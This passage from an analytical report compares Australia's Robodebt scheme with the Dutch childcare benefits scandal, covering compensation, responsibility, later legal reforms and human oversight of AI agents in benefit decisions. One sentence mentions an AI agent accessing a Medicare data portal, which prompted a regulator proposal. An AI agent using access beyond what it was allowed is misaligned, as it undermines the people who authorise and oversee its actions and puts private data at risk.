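That comparison holds only while the state cannot tell the two groups apart. Once someone inside the organisation knew of a usable record, the alternative to paying everyone was to look the letters up, at least before a settlement of several hundred thousand euros. A generous rule was justified for the first €30,000, when speed mattered and the records seemed unusable. It is much harder to defend for the large individual claims that followed, because staff were examining those files anyway.

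The government has since moved some way towards this. It now consults the record in new applications, objections and court cases, and Eerenberg is considering whether to use it in the follow-up schemes. Its approach in court has changed completely. According to an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (the House), in the 2022–23 parliamentary year the government chose not to appeal against a ruling that it had acted unlawfully towards parents, because it did not want to face a victim in court. Some MPs want to go further. In September 2026, *Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie* (Ceulemans, 2026) called for an immediate end to compensation without prior checks.

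### The queue for further damages

Wrong payments also harm the people the money was meant for. According to Hart van Nederland, help for real victims took longer because the government had recognised so many people who were not victims.

Parents with larger losses have to show how the scandal harmed their income, housing, health or family life. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which uses it to work out an amount, or list their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website. The website can produce an offer within a month, and SGH takes about three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Four in five parents still choose SGH, which is not surprising, since the website requires them to document their own losses for a government that once took away their benefits over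 paperwork.

SGH was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026. Palmen said it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, and appointed a taskforce to speed up the work. Those figures imply that roughly 10,000 claims remained to be completed, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026) cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim. In October the government told parliament that slow handling of objections to the full assessments was also putting the target at risk (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

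The ministry has tried to shorten the queue by simplifying the assessment, using largely standard amounts for each kind of loss. This brings back some of the inaccuracy of the flat payment in return for speed. It is probably the right choice for most families, as long as those with unusual losses can still ask somebody to examine their case.

### Liability to the children

The children of recognised parents received fixed payments of their own, such as the €10,000 and €8,000 paid to the three children in the Midden-Nederland case. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held that one family's children were entitled to more. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains the court's reasoning.

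The Benefits Office had reclaimed large sums from the children's mother for 2007 and 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding her housing, healthcare and child benefits. The state had accepted liability to her but argued that this gave the children no claim. The judges agreed that liability to the mother did not automatically extend to her children, because the rules the state had broken exist to protect the parent who applies for the benefit.

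They found the state liable on a different ground. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges a government to take account of a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. These children depended on the family's income. The state could have foreseen that eight years of reclaims, each making the next harder to bear, would push the family into serious hardship. It had paid too little attention to how that would affect the children, and so had breached an unwritten duty of care towards the children themselves.

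The judges stressed that this was an exceptional case and that the ruling does not make the state liable to every child in the scandal. They did not have enough information to set an amount, so they planned a further hearing and urged both sides to settle. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, put questions about the judgment to the state secretary on 3 December. The two cases brought by children in 2026 had opposite outcomes because in one family the parents had not answered the office's letters, while in the other the office had unlawfully reclaimed benefits for years. A flat payment could not have reflected that difference, and if other children sue, judges will have to establish the facts for each family.

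## Was the fault in the policy or in the missing case review?

In November 2026 the judges in The Hague examined what eight years of reclaims had done to one family. The Benefits Office could have done this while it was still reclaiming the money, just as Human Services could have asked employers in which fortnights someone had worked. People who have studied the two scandals disagree about how much difference that would have made. Some think the main fault was the missing case review, while others blame the policies and think officials who examined every case would still have enforced them. The answer affects the remedy, because adding staff to a process does little good if they have to apply the same bad rule.

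### Two explanations

Those who blame the missing case review argue that Robodebt's wrong debts went through because the scheme removed the employee who would have examined each case. What someone owes depends on details such as which fortnights they worked. An employee examining the case would find those details or notice that they were missing, and would then correct the decision or hold it back.

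The Royal Commission came close to this position in its chapter on automation. It called "removing the human element" from Robodebt a "key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the Commission also described the system as "extremely rigid", because the software would keep applying its coded rules until people changed them. But the Commission did not call automation the only cause, and it also criticised careless design and the suppression of concerns, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

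Those who blame the policy trace the fault to an earlier decision by officials, either to treat an annual total as proof of fortnightly income or to reclaim a year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. That decision was unlawful, or at least unjust, and the staff and software carried it out as instructed. Other staff or better software would have produced the same debts.

The Australian sociologist Paul Henman took this side in a 2025 paper subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". According to Carney, Henman blames an "overly responsive" public service culture, which he describes with the phrase "useful idiots". *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes Anton van den Hengel, who heads an AI research centre in Adelaide, as calling the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale".

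Both sides agree that averaging could not prove a debt. They disagree about whether an employee who saw the problem would have corrected it, which depends on what the employee was allowed to do. The Royal Commission's ranking of five differences between Robodebt and the older reviews gives some support to those who blame the policy. Its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), lists the removal of staff fourth. The "first and major" difference was that the department treated tax data as its main evidence and acted on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

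### The Dutch file-checkers

The Dutch scandal is hard to explain by a lack of human review. Officials opened files, compared contracts with invoices and sometimes phoned the parents, but they still demanded back the whole year's benefit. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), tax authority staff also spoke dismissively to parents.

These officials were not carrying out case review at all, because they had no power to change the result. They lacked that power because of the rule, so restoring case review would have meant changing the policy. In the Dutch case, the policy and the missing case review were therefore largely the same fault.

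Norway had a similar scandal in which examining individuals helped even less. From at least 2012 to 2019, its welfare agency wrongly required some benefit recipients to stay in the country, under national law that conflicted with European rules. It made at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands, and courts wrongly convicted at least 80 people of fraud. The judges could have acquitted them, but they applied the same mistaken view of the law. In Michigan, an automated system made about 34,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud, but Norway's case shows that wrong accusations can happen on a large scale without software.

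The file-checkers did make one difference. Employees who could not correct a decision could still see that it was wrong, and in 2014 some told their managers so. In Robodebt's online phase, nobody in the department looked at cases where people did not reply, where averaging did the most damage, so staff gave no such warnings about them.

### The older Australian reviews

The reviews that Human Services carried out before 2015 are evidence against blaming only the policy. The department applied the same law to the same kind of tax data as it later did under Robodebt, and its officers sometimes averaged income too, but this apparently caused few complaints. The harm followed when the department stopped asking employers for pay records.

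Henman's side can correctly reply that averaging as a last resort and averaging by default were different policies, and that ministers and officials chose the second to save money. But the difference was that averaging as a last resort came only after an investigation, so anyone who gives this reply accepts that losing the case review did much of the harm.

The small number of complaints is also weak evidence that the older debts were correct. In 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the period the employer had reported. Some of the older debts probably failed that test too. An officer who had checked with the employer and the recipient was much less likely to average the income of someone who had worked for only half the year, so case review reduced the harm from averaging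 but did not fix its legal weakness.

The manual phase that began in July 2015 separates the effect of software from that of case review, because staff handled the cases but no longer asked employers for records. Having staff involved did not protect people who did not reply. Staff averaged their income the same way the online system did a year later, with the same result.

The software did matter, because the expected savings depended on the scale it made possible. Van den Hengel is right that people made the decision, but it was financially viable only because of the software. InnovationAus similarly argues that the policy is inseparable from the technology that put it into practice.

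### Four changes that might have prevented the harm

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would have helped. The table compares four possible changes.

| Change | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with full powers examines each case before the demand goes out | False debts disappear wherever pay records exist, but staff reach only about a tenth of the planned cases | A €9,000 demand can fall to €180, unless the reviewer assumes fraud |
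| A reviewer examines each case but has to follow the rule | Averaged debts remain, though some software errors disappear | Nothing changes, because this was the actual practice |
| Auditors examine a random sample | They find out how many averaged debts are false | They find the fault only if they look beyond the rule |
| An independent lawyer checks the rule before launch | The scheme very likely stops or goes to parliament | The rule probably passes |

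Reviewers with full powers would have helped Australians most, partly because there were so few reviewers. If every case had needed a proper review, most people would never have received a letter. The government would have lost less money than this suggests, because the earlier reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money.

A review could not have prevented all the harm, however. The Royal Commission also considered it unreasonable to demand money years later from people who had long since spent it, even if they owed it. A reviewer could have confirmed that such a debt was accurate, but the decision to go back five years was a matter of policy.

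The department also used case review to protect the policy. In early 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her averaged debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt, because her income had not been steady. Human Services then recalculated it from other evidence, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case before the court ruled on averaging. Masterton got the correct result, but the department went on averaging other people's income for months.

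Dutch reviewers with full powers could have reduced most of the debts, as the proportional rule later did, but they might not always have used those powers well. Officials did have to judge individual conduct when they decided whether a debt came from intent or gross negligence, and they could seldom justify applying either label. The comparison is imperfect because they sometimes relied on the size of the debt instead. Still, reviewers who believed that most of the parents they dealt with were fraudsters might not have been more lenient if they had been given a choice.

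A sample audit would have exposed the fault in Robodebt's income averaging. In the Netherlands, the result would have depended on what the auditors counted as an error. If they had checked only whether staff followed the all-or-nothing rule, they would have concluded that the office was doing well. To find the fault in the rule itself, they would have needed to compare the sum reclaimed with the sum the parent had failed to pay.

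The two schemes differ most in how much a legal check could have helped. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in its 2015 form. It described the most effective safeguard as a formal opinion from an independent adviser, attached to the proposal that ministers receive. But the Dutch office did obtain legal advice in 2009, which called its strict reading of the law arguable, and the highest administrative court then upheld that reading for years.

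Even in Australia, a legal check guards only against illegality. The Royal Commission noted that a law permitting averaging would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits for years, and was certain that parliament and the public would have resisted it. But if such a law had passed, someone who had lost a job and claimed benefits honestly would lawfully have faced the same demand. Carney imagines a programme identical to Robodebt but legal, and doubts that the safeguards of the time would have ended it without a change of government.

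The evidence favours the view that the harm began with the policy, because both staff and software produced wrong debts when they followed the rule. The lack of case review explains more of the harm in Australia than in the Netherlands, and it explains how many people were harmed better than why the harm occurred.

Much of the scholarship combines the two explanations or adds others. The University of Antwerp attributes the Dutch affair to legal, political and socio-economic factors as well as machine learning. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024) examines together the scheme's sponsors, its users and the people it affected. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that a simple program written by people can reflect the prejudices of its time as much as one trained on data, and cites political talk of a "welfare cop".

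The legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester has compared the Dutch case with others abroad, focusing on the failure of parliaments and courts to restrain governments. In Carney's summary, he attributes this failure to political pressure for tougher welfare conditions, little interest in scrutinising government algorithms, complicated appeal procedures and a lack of legal aid. These factors help explain why the two schemes lasted so long, but they explain less about why officials chose these rules.

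### Whose reasons the schemes followed

A system meets the tracking condition if its results change with the facts that matter to the people directing it. Whether the Australian and Dutch systems met it depends on whether the relevant reasons come from the statute, the ministers or the budget.

Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. Suppose two people each earned A$20,800 in a year, received benefit for the same 13 fortnights and declared no income. One earned A$800 every fortnight and, under the simplified income test used earlier, was overpaid A$4,225. The other earned A$1,600 in each of the 13 fortnights without benefit and owed nothing. If both employers reported a full year of work, the software produced a debt of A$4,225 for each person. The debt did not depend on when they earned the income, which the Act treated as decisive, so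 Robodebt clearly failed to follow the statute.

The scheme did not serve the ministers' stated aims much better. Scott Morrison had spoken of stopping people who cheated. Yet in the earlier example, averaging produced a debt A$975 too small for the person who hid A$1,200 in every second fortnight, and a demand for A$4,225 for the honest person who had lost a job. The scheme most reliably followed the number of discrepancies, and therefore the savings forecast in the budget. Even that forecast was a poor guide to the scheme's actual effect on the budget, which was a large loss.

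Officials may also have acted on wishes that they attributed to the minister but that he had not expressed, which would have left him no chance to correct them. Serena Wilson testified that a colleague had told her Morrison wanted a version without new legislation. Morrison denied it, and according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, every official who gave evidence confirmed that he had not said this to them. This fits the criticism that the public service was too eager to please, an eagerness that ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* describes as one of the main causes the Royal Commission identified.

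The Dutch case is less clear. Until October 2019 the Benefits Office followed the statutes as the country's highest administrative court interpreted them, but it did not act on ministers' 2013 promise to parliament to distinguish deliberate fraud from honest error.

People in charge sometimes saw reasons for an exception, but the practice hardly changed. Frans Weekers, Eric Wiebes and the Benefits Office's own managers all favoured a milder approach at some point, but the office went on reclaiming whole benefits until 2019. Rules this strict may sometimes be necessary, but then the people in charge need a reliable way to change them when they learn something new.

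### Who knew and who could decide

The tracing condition requires one person who could understand a system's effects and recognise their own responsibility for them. In a public agency, that person also needs the authority to stop the system. The approval of Robodebt in 2015 did not meet this condition, because nobody had both the knowledge and the authority.

The division widened before the online system started. Morrison left the portfolio in September 2015. In early 2016 Mark Withnell, who had been in charge of the proposal, handed responsibility for customer compliance to Karen Harfield. Harfield later told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she had learned that the department was applying averaging to more people than it had intended, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022). Withnell had known from the beginning that the plan relied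 on averaging. Staff changes like these are normal, and an agency can easily lose track of a rule's known weaknesses while its software continues to apply the rule.

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a result that each can point to somebody else, and nobody seems responsible for the whole. This can happen even when people behave reasonably, as Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee shows. For six to eight weeks before the budget, its members met almost constantly, in sessions of four to six hours, while parliament was also sitting. They relied on summaries by the Department of Finance, which depended on what the two departments had certified. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepts that ministers could not have done their work in any other way. But under this arrangement, one false sentence from an official can reach the whole Cabinet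 through people who each have a good excuse for passing it on.

By 2018 ignorance was a much weaker excuse. That August, Social Services received draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that the department could not determine a person's entitlement by averaging income reported to the tax office. It is uncertain how many senior officials understood the advice, but Social Services was responsible for the law and could have raised the matter with Human Services at once. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

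No inquiry has established who chose the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, but the decision to stop the benefits of whole groups is easier to trace. The head of the tax administration had the authority to approve it, and he did so after a colleague had warned that perhaps a fifth of the affected parents were innocent. That decision probably meets the tracing condition, which is a reason to blame those responsible.

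### Deliberate ignorance

Some people did not know about the harm because they had avoided finding out. In *Ignoring harm, saving face*, Hannah and Botterill use the Royal Commission's evidence to argue that strategic ignorance helped sustain Robodebt. In *The Organization of Ignorance*, Van Krieken (2024) draws on similar research into how organisations produce ignorance to study Robodebt, and Carney quotes Van Krieken's phrase "systemic, wilful ignorance".

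According to RealKM Magazine's *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025), Hannah and Botterill describe four ways in which officials in the two departments avoided knowledge:

- They avoided consultation. Human Services rejected proposals for meetings from the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, and ignored or dismissed front-line staff who raised concerns.
- They did not ask. Social Services staff who had objected to the plan showed little curiosity about what Human Services then built.
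- They kept doubts out of writing. Staff softened their objections in messages to the other department, and managers told some of them not to write things down.
- They concentrated on matters of little importance, such as how the website worked, and repeated that the way the department assessed income had not changed.

For example, the consultancy PwC quickly concluded that the scheme was not fit for purpose and told the department so orally. The department paid in full but did not want the final report, which the consultants came to call the "non-report". The evidence about who decided this is weaker. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission ordered PwC to produce its records, none of the eight documents it supplied recorded the department deciding that PwC need not finish the report. The Commission also found that the department's head had not acted corruptly.

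Whether ignorance was divided or deliberate matters for responsibility. Someone who had access to the relevant facts but chose not to look was in a position to understand the system, so the tracing condition can still be met, whereas someone who never had access was not in that position. Holmes and Kilgour's disagreement over Morrison is partly about which description fits him.

The two kinds of ignorance also need different remedies. Departments can combine knowledge that was divided between them by sharing their legal advice. But sharing won't help if an official would rather not receive a report, so somebody outside the department must have the power to demand the report and publish it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked again about the legality of averaging in 2018, but Human Services persuaded his office to leave the subject out of its 2019 report.

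### Did the schemes do what their directors wanted?

A more radical objection is that control never failed and only the aims were wrong. On this view, governments wanted to cut spending and look tough on people who claimed benefits, and the schemes did both. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call Robodebt a malign process that was meant, "either directly or collaterally", to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. The Royal Commission also saw Robodebt as the product of an attitude that treats people on benefits as "an entry on the debit side of the Budget". If this is right, better audits and more careful reviewers would have made a bad policy run more smoothly. Ball, in *Efficiency isn't enough*, likewise distinguishes "doing the thing right" from doing the right thing.

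The objection is strongest where the directors knew what they were choosing, as senior Dutch officials did when they approved the group approach. The savings target, which rewarded wrongful refusals as much as justified ones, was also a flaw in the plan itself rather than in how it was carried out.

It describes what Cabinet approved in Australia much less well. Whatever ministers thought of benefit recipients, the proposal before them did not include treating an annual average as proof of a debt. A government can hardly have succeeded in directing a scheme if it was misled about the method and lost money instead of saving it.

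This defence is much weaker after December 2016, when the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the human services minister. The council explained that averaging produced inaccurate debts, that the department was adding penalties without establishing that it had contacted people, and that debt collection often began without warning. The press was reporting the same problems. Ministers still defended the scheme in public for almost three more years. Some of them believed the assurances of their departments and, later, the Ombudsman's report, but they had received a clear account of the harm and chose to continue.

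Whether they wanted the harm is a separate question. The Royal Commission saw "obliviousness to, or worse a callous disregard" for the position of people who could not deal with an online system. That falls short of an intention to hurt them. Indifference fits the evidence better because it explains why nobody measured how many debts were false. Someone who cared only about the savings did not need that number, although someone who set out to frighten benefit recipients would not have needed it either.

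The Dutch ministers are harder to classify. Direction failed on the all-or-nothing rule, since Weekers and Wiebes had doubts about it but could not change the practice. But they did get the tough approach to fraud that they and most of parliament had asked for, and they seldom asked how it affected families who had made a mistake.

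## Rules for automated government decisions since 2023

If the harm in both scandals began with the rules, the most valuable reforms are those that expose a bad rule or force an agency to change it. Most reforms Australia has enacted since 2023 instead help people contest decisions in their own cases, or help investigators after someone has noticed a problem.

### A framework promised twice

Two of the 56 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with automation. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Agencies that automate decisions would have to give people a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and let independent experts examine their algorithms and business rules (the instructions the software applies). In recommendation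 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness, bias and usability.

The review path would correct individual decisions, while published business rules and an audit body would address the rules themselves. Publishing the rules might have been enough to shorten Robodebt. According to Carney, the Victoria Legal Aid solicitors and Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister in the two Federal Court challenges, could not find out exactly how the scheme worked. Publishing the averaging formula would have shown welfare lawyers what to challenge.

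Commissioner Holmes asked only that the government "consider" these steps, so it could have accepted them without promising a law, but it went further. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and committed the government to a comprehensive legal framework for automated decisions. But the government refused Holmes's closing request to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, arguing that ministers must be able to disagree freely in private. The public therefore still has no right to see details of a future scheme if they appear only in Cabinet papers.

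The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. Carney mainly criticises the department's consultation paper for neglecting who would monitor and enforce the rules. The law firm Gadens reported that the government did not return to the subject until July 2026, when it announced a framework for a second time, with the Attorney-General in charge.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to the summary on OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating, explain automated decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register, give the Ombudsman audit powers and generally ban agencies from automating discretionary judgements. That ban would not have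 stopped Robodebt, because whether somebody was overpaid is not a matter of discretion. The audits and risk assessments would have been more useful against Robodebt.

By 2026, the government had twice committed to safeguards, but no statute had followed. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported that there was still no government commitment, which was not strictly correct.

### What had become law by December 2026

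The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| New tribunal can publish its reasons in welfare cases | In force since October 2024 | Single decisions, and the rule if agencies apply the reasoning to other cases |
| Tribunal can refer recurring faults to ministers, agencies and a review council | In force since October 2024 | The rule |
| Officials must help the Ombudsman's investigations | Enacted in 2025 | Both |
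| Privacy policies must disclose automated decisions | Enacted in 2024, applies from 10 December 2026 | Neither directly |
| Notices must state that a computer made a disability scheme decision | Added to the scheme's act in 2026 | Single decisions |
| General legal framework (17.1) | Not enacted | Both |
| Audit body for automated decisions (17.2) | Not created | The rule |
| Chaney's bill | Introduced, not passed | Both |

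The privacy rule requires an agency to disclose that a program makes or substantially helps to make decisions, but not how the program works. Government policy also requires agencies to publish statements on their use of AI. Carney cites a February 2026 evaluation that found patchy compliance.

Automation is spreading quickly before any general law governs it, for example in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The government says the scheme's 2026 provisions automate only specific administrative actions and preserve the role of human officials and the right to review. Carney considers the required notice promising, but doubts it will help people unless it tells them enough to dispute the result.

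No existing body matches the one Holmes described. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but Carney finds its enforcement powers unclear. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports a further proposal, made after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal.

### Carney's stress test

Carney asked how the reformed system would cope with another flawed scheme. He imagined a lawful scheme otherwise identical to Robodebt, and another that used a sophisticated machine-learning or language model and promised results just as attractive to politicians. He then followed a wrong decision through the stages at which somebody might stop it.

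The person affected would first have to discover that a faulty program was involved. The new privacy rule might reveal that a program existed. A freedom of information request could confirm it, but only if somebody already suspected it and asked.

People would then have to reach the tribunal, which very few did under Robodebt. Internal review still comes first, and the department allows itself 49 days for it. The tribunal can review only a "decision", which since a High Court ruling in 1990 has generally meant the final step in a process. During Robodebt, the department sometimes avoided making a decision. The tribunal therefore still cannot review the algorithm that sorts unemployed people into employment programmes, although people can lose their benefit if they do not meet their programme's requirements. The government said in May 2026 that it would replace the algorithm.

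People who do reach the tribunal are better protected than before. It can publish anonymised reasons and send important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. Carney thinks this has closed the loophole that let Human Services lose case after case in private. But the protection depends on the tribunal using these powers. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July, roughly 2 per cent. A department can also still give up a case before anyone rules on it, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton.

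The process is weakest at the step from correcting one decision to correcting the rule behind it. Once the tribunal's president refers a recurring fault, the agency has three months to report what it has done, but nothing guarantees that it will change the rule. An agency sending letters at Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 a week could send about 260,000 more in that time.

The tribunal has used this route once. Services Australia's computers had misapplied the law when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The president reported the problem in December 2024, and in March 2025 the review council declined to hold an inquiry. The department had already paused recovery of the debts, much sooner than Human Services did with Robodebt, and parliament later settled the matter with retrospective legislation and a compensation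 scheme. In Britain, the government refused to change its Universal Credit benefit after adverse findings on a similar timing problem, arguing that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

Carney concludes that the reforms have largely restored protection for individuals, but that protection against a faulty rule remains mostly untested. That protection depends almost entirely on complaints, and few people complain. He also doubts that consultation would catch a bad scheme before launch, because governments keep large savings measures secret until the budget. He would start such schemes as trials and put them under a regulator with enforcement powers. Robodebt's pilots show that a trial helps only if it measures how many decisions are wrong.

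He also objects to laws that reserve the strongest safeguards for "high-risk" systems. Each error in the overlapping pay periods was small, so an official might have classed the calculation as low risk, but the errors added up over years and across a great many people. This is a good objection to judging risk by the size of one decision, but it is less persuasive against risk tiers as such, because a law could count the people affected. Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, defends "minimal, risk-based" requirements as a way to keep the burden on agencies small.

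### The Targeted Compliance Framework

When Carney was writing, Australia already had a real case in the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit. They collect points and see on a phone app whether they are in the green, orange or red zone. Penalties include suspending or cancelling their payments.

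In April 2022 parliament made one kind of payment cancellation discretionary, so officials had to consider whether to impose it. The software kept cancelling payments as if this were still compulsory. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the problem in *Automation in the TCF*, published in August 2025. According to Shepparton News, the Ombudsman found that the department had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people by July 2024, and many of them had to produce detailed old documents to get their money back.

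The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) stopped these cancellations in July 2024, ten months after recognising the problem. It explained the pause to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) that November, according to ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024). ACOSS reported that DEWR paused more penalties in 2025 because of legal and operational failures that affected over 10,000 people, and demanded an end to the whole framework.

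In Robodebt, the software faithfully applied a harsh rule that officials and ministers had adopted. Here, unusually, parliament had chosen a milder rule, but the software kept applying the old one. The system therefore no longer reflected parliament's reasons for changing the law, and the fix had to include both changing the program and returning human judgement to each case.

No appeal brought the error to light. The department acted on legal advice, an improvement on Robodebt, when advice stayed in draft for years. The tribunal's new referral powers did not yet exist when the first pause began, so this is only a partial test of them. The case is stronger evidence against relying on an agency's internal management. Carney notes that the Ombudsman found failures also seen in Robodebt, including poor coordination between policy staff and lawyers, missing records of advice and weak quality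 checks.

According to DEWR, two elements resumed on 26 October 2026. The department can again cancel the payments of people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks and suspend the payments of people who refuse work. It expects to restart the remaining elements in early 2027.

The department argues that the system now works as the law requires. In DEWR's August *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, its secretary promised to restart a penalty only once satisfied that staff and software would apply it lawfully. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the department cites IT changes, better guidance and training. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always take part in decisions on penalties. It has also begun inviting people to claim compensation without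 waiting for them to apply.

In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) published the objections of five groups that sit on the department's reference group for the framework. They say the department has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the helpline to dispute a penalty. They also say the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. The 964 unlawful cancellations cannot be used to calculate an error rate for those payments, since they appear to concern a different power.

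The two sides also contradict each other about staff involvement. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the department can cancel payments "without human oversight". Both accounts could be partly true, because an official who takes part may only confirm what the system proposes. The important question is whether that role amounts to case review.

The critics have the better argument on timing. In 2022 parliament required the department to issue a framework of digital protections, and in October 2026 the department was still considering comments on a draft. Waiting for the framework before resuming penalties would have meant a few more months of payments to some people who had broken the rules. If 5 per cent of 80,000 cancellations a year were wrong, 4,000 people would wrongly lose their income. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings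 of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports welfare groups' fears that some could be left without money for food or rent.

### The Dutch changes

In December 2019, before it regulated the software, the Dutch government replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a proportional benefit. This is the most effective reform in either country, because it reduces a wrong debt even for a parent who never objects.

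In 2020 the Dutch parliament added the hardship clause it had left out of the general benefits law fifteen years earlier. Since 2021 that law has also allowed the Benefits Office to reclaim less than the full sum when full repayment would be disproportionate. Both provisions remain in force. They apply mainly to individual decisions and give staff the power that the file-checkers lacked. How much they help depends on whether staff recognise hardship, and a parent who doesn't mention it may still get a standard demand.

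The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. Agencies had no statutory duty to take part at first, so they could leave out the systems that most needed scrutiny. The register can change a rule only if someone outside reads an entry and objects. An entry listing the risk-classification model's indicators would have shown that nationality raised a family's risk score, but it would not have revealed the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied by hand.

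### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Systems that do only minor or preparatory work are exempt unless they profile individuals.

Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and test for accuracy. They must design the systems so that a person can understand and override their output. A public body that uses one must assign competent staff to oversee it, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, and register it in an EU database. The body must tell people that it is using the system, and they can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

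The act therefore covers both the rule, through data checks and the rights assessment, and the single decision, through human oversight and the right to an explanation. Its main gap is its definition of AI, which leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a program, so the act very probably would not have covered it at all. The Dutch risk-classification model learned from examples and profiled applicants, so the act would probably cover it, but not the repayment rule that made its selections so costly. Maarten Bouwmeester, whom Carney cites, likewise argues that the act's risk-based approach misses important government systems.

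These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they significantly change the design before then. A benefits agency could therefore keep using an existing scoring model for almost four more years before these duties apply to it. EU data protection law, under which the Dutch authority fined the Ministry of Finance, already applies.

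## What the two schemes imply for operations run by AI

Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation, and the Dutch risk-classification model only chose which applications staff would check. Neither could examine a case. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, can read the documents in a file, question a claimant or an employer, and take unusual circumstances into account.

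People who put an AI agent in charge of decisions are in the same position as the officials who ran these schemes. They write the agent's instructions, set its targets and choose the thresholds at which it acts, and the agent applies these to everybody. If Dutch officials had told an agent to reclaim a whole year's benefit whenever a family had left part of its childcare costs unpaid, the agent could have read each family's file carefully and still demanded €9,000.

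The main reason for not examining each case was the cost, which would be far lower for an operation run by AI. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) measures how well general-purpose models answer questions about SNAP, the American food-aid programme. The best model in October 2026 cost US$3.95 per question. At that price per case, one pass over Robodebt's 866,857 planned cases would have cost about US$3.4 million, and even ten times that would have been a small fraction of the A$1.2 billion that Human Services expected to gain. An agent reading Ms H's file would probably have noticed that she had told Centrelink she had left her job, which the officers handling her case overlooked. It could also have written to the employers of people who never replied.

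This would not be case review, so somebody has to test the agent's judgement. The best model scored 77 per cent in the Vals AI test, which leaves a lot of room for mistakes. The score does not give an error rate for benefit decisions, because the test concerns advice and the models had no access to agencies' internal manuals. In the original study, letting models ask follow-up questions raised scores by about 24 points, whereas web search alone added fewer than five. Robodebt also went wrong mainly because it lacked facts about the person.

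### A person behind each decision

Governments usually respond by requiring a person to approve what the software proposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this person "in the loop". Someone "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions, and someone "over the loop" directs it at the policy level by setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

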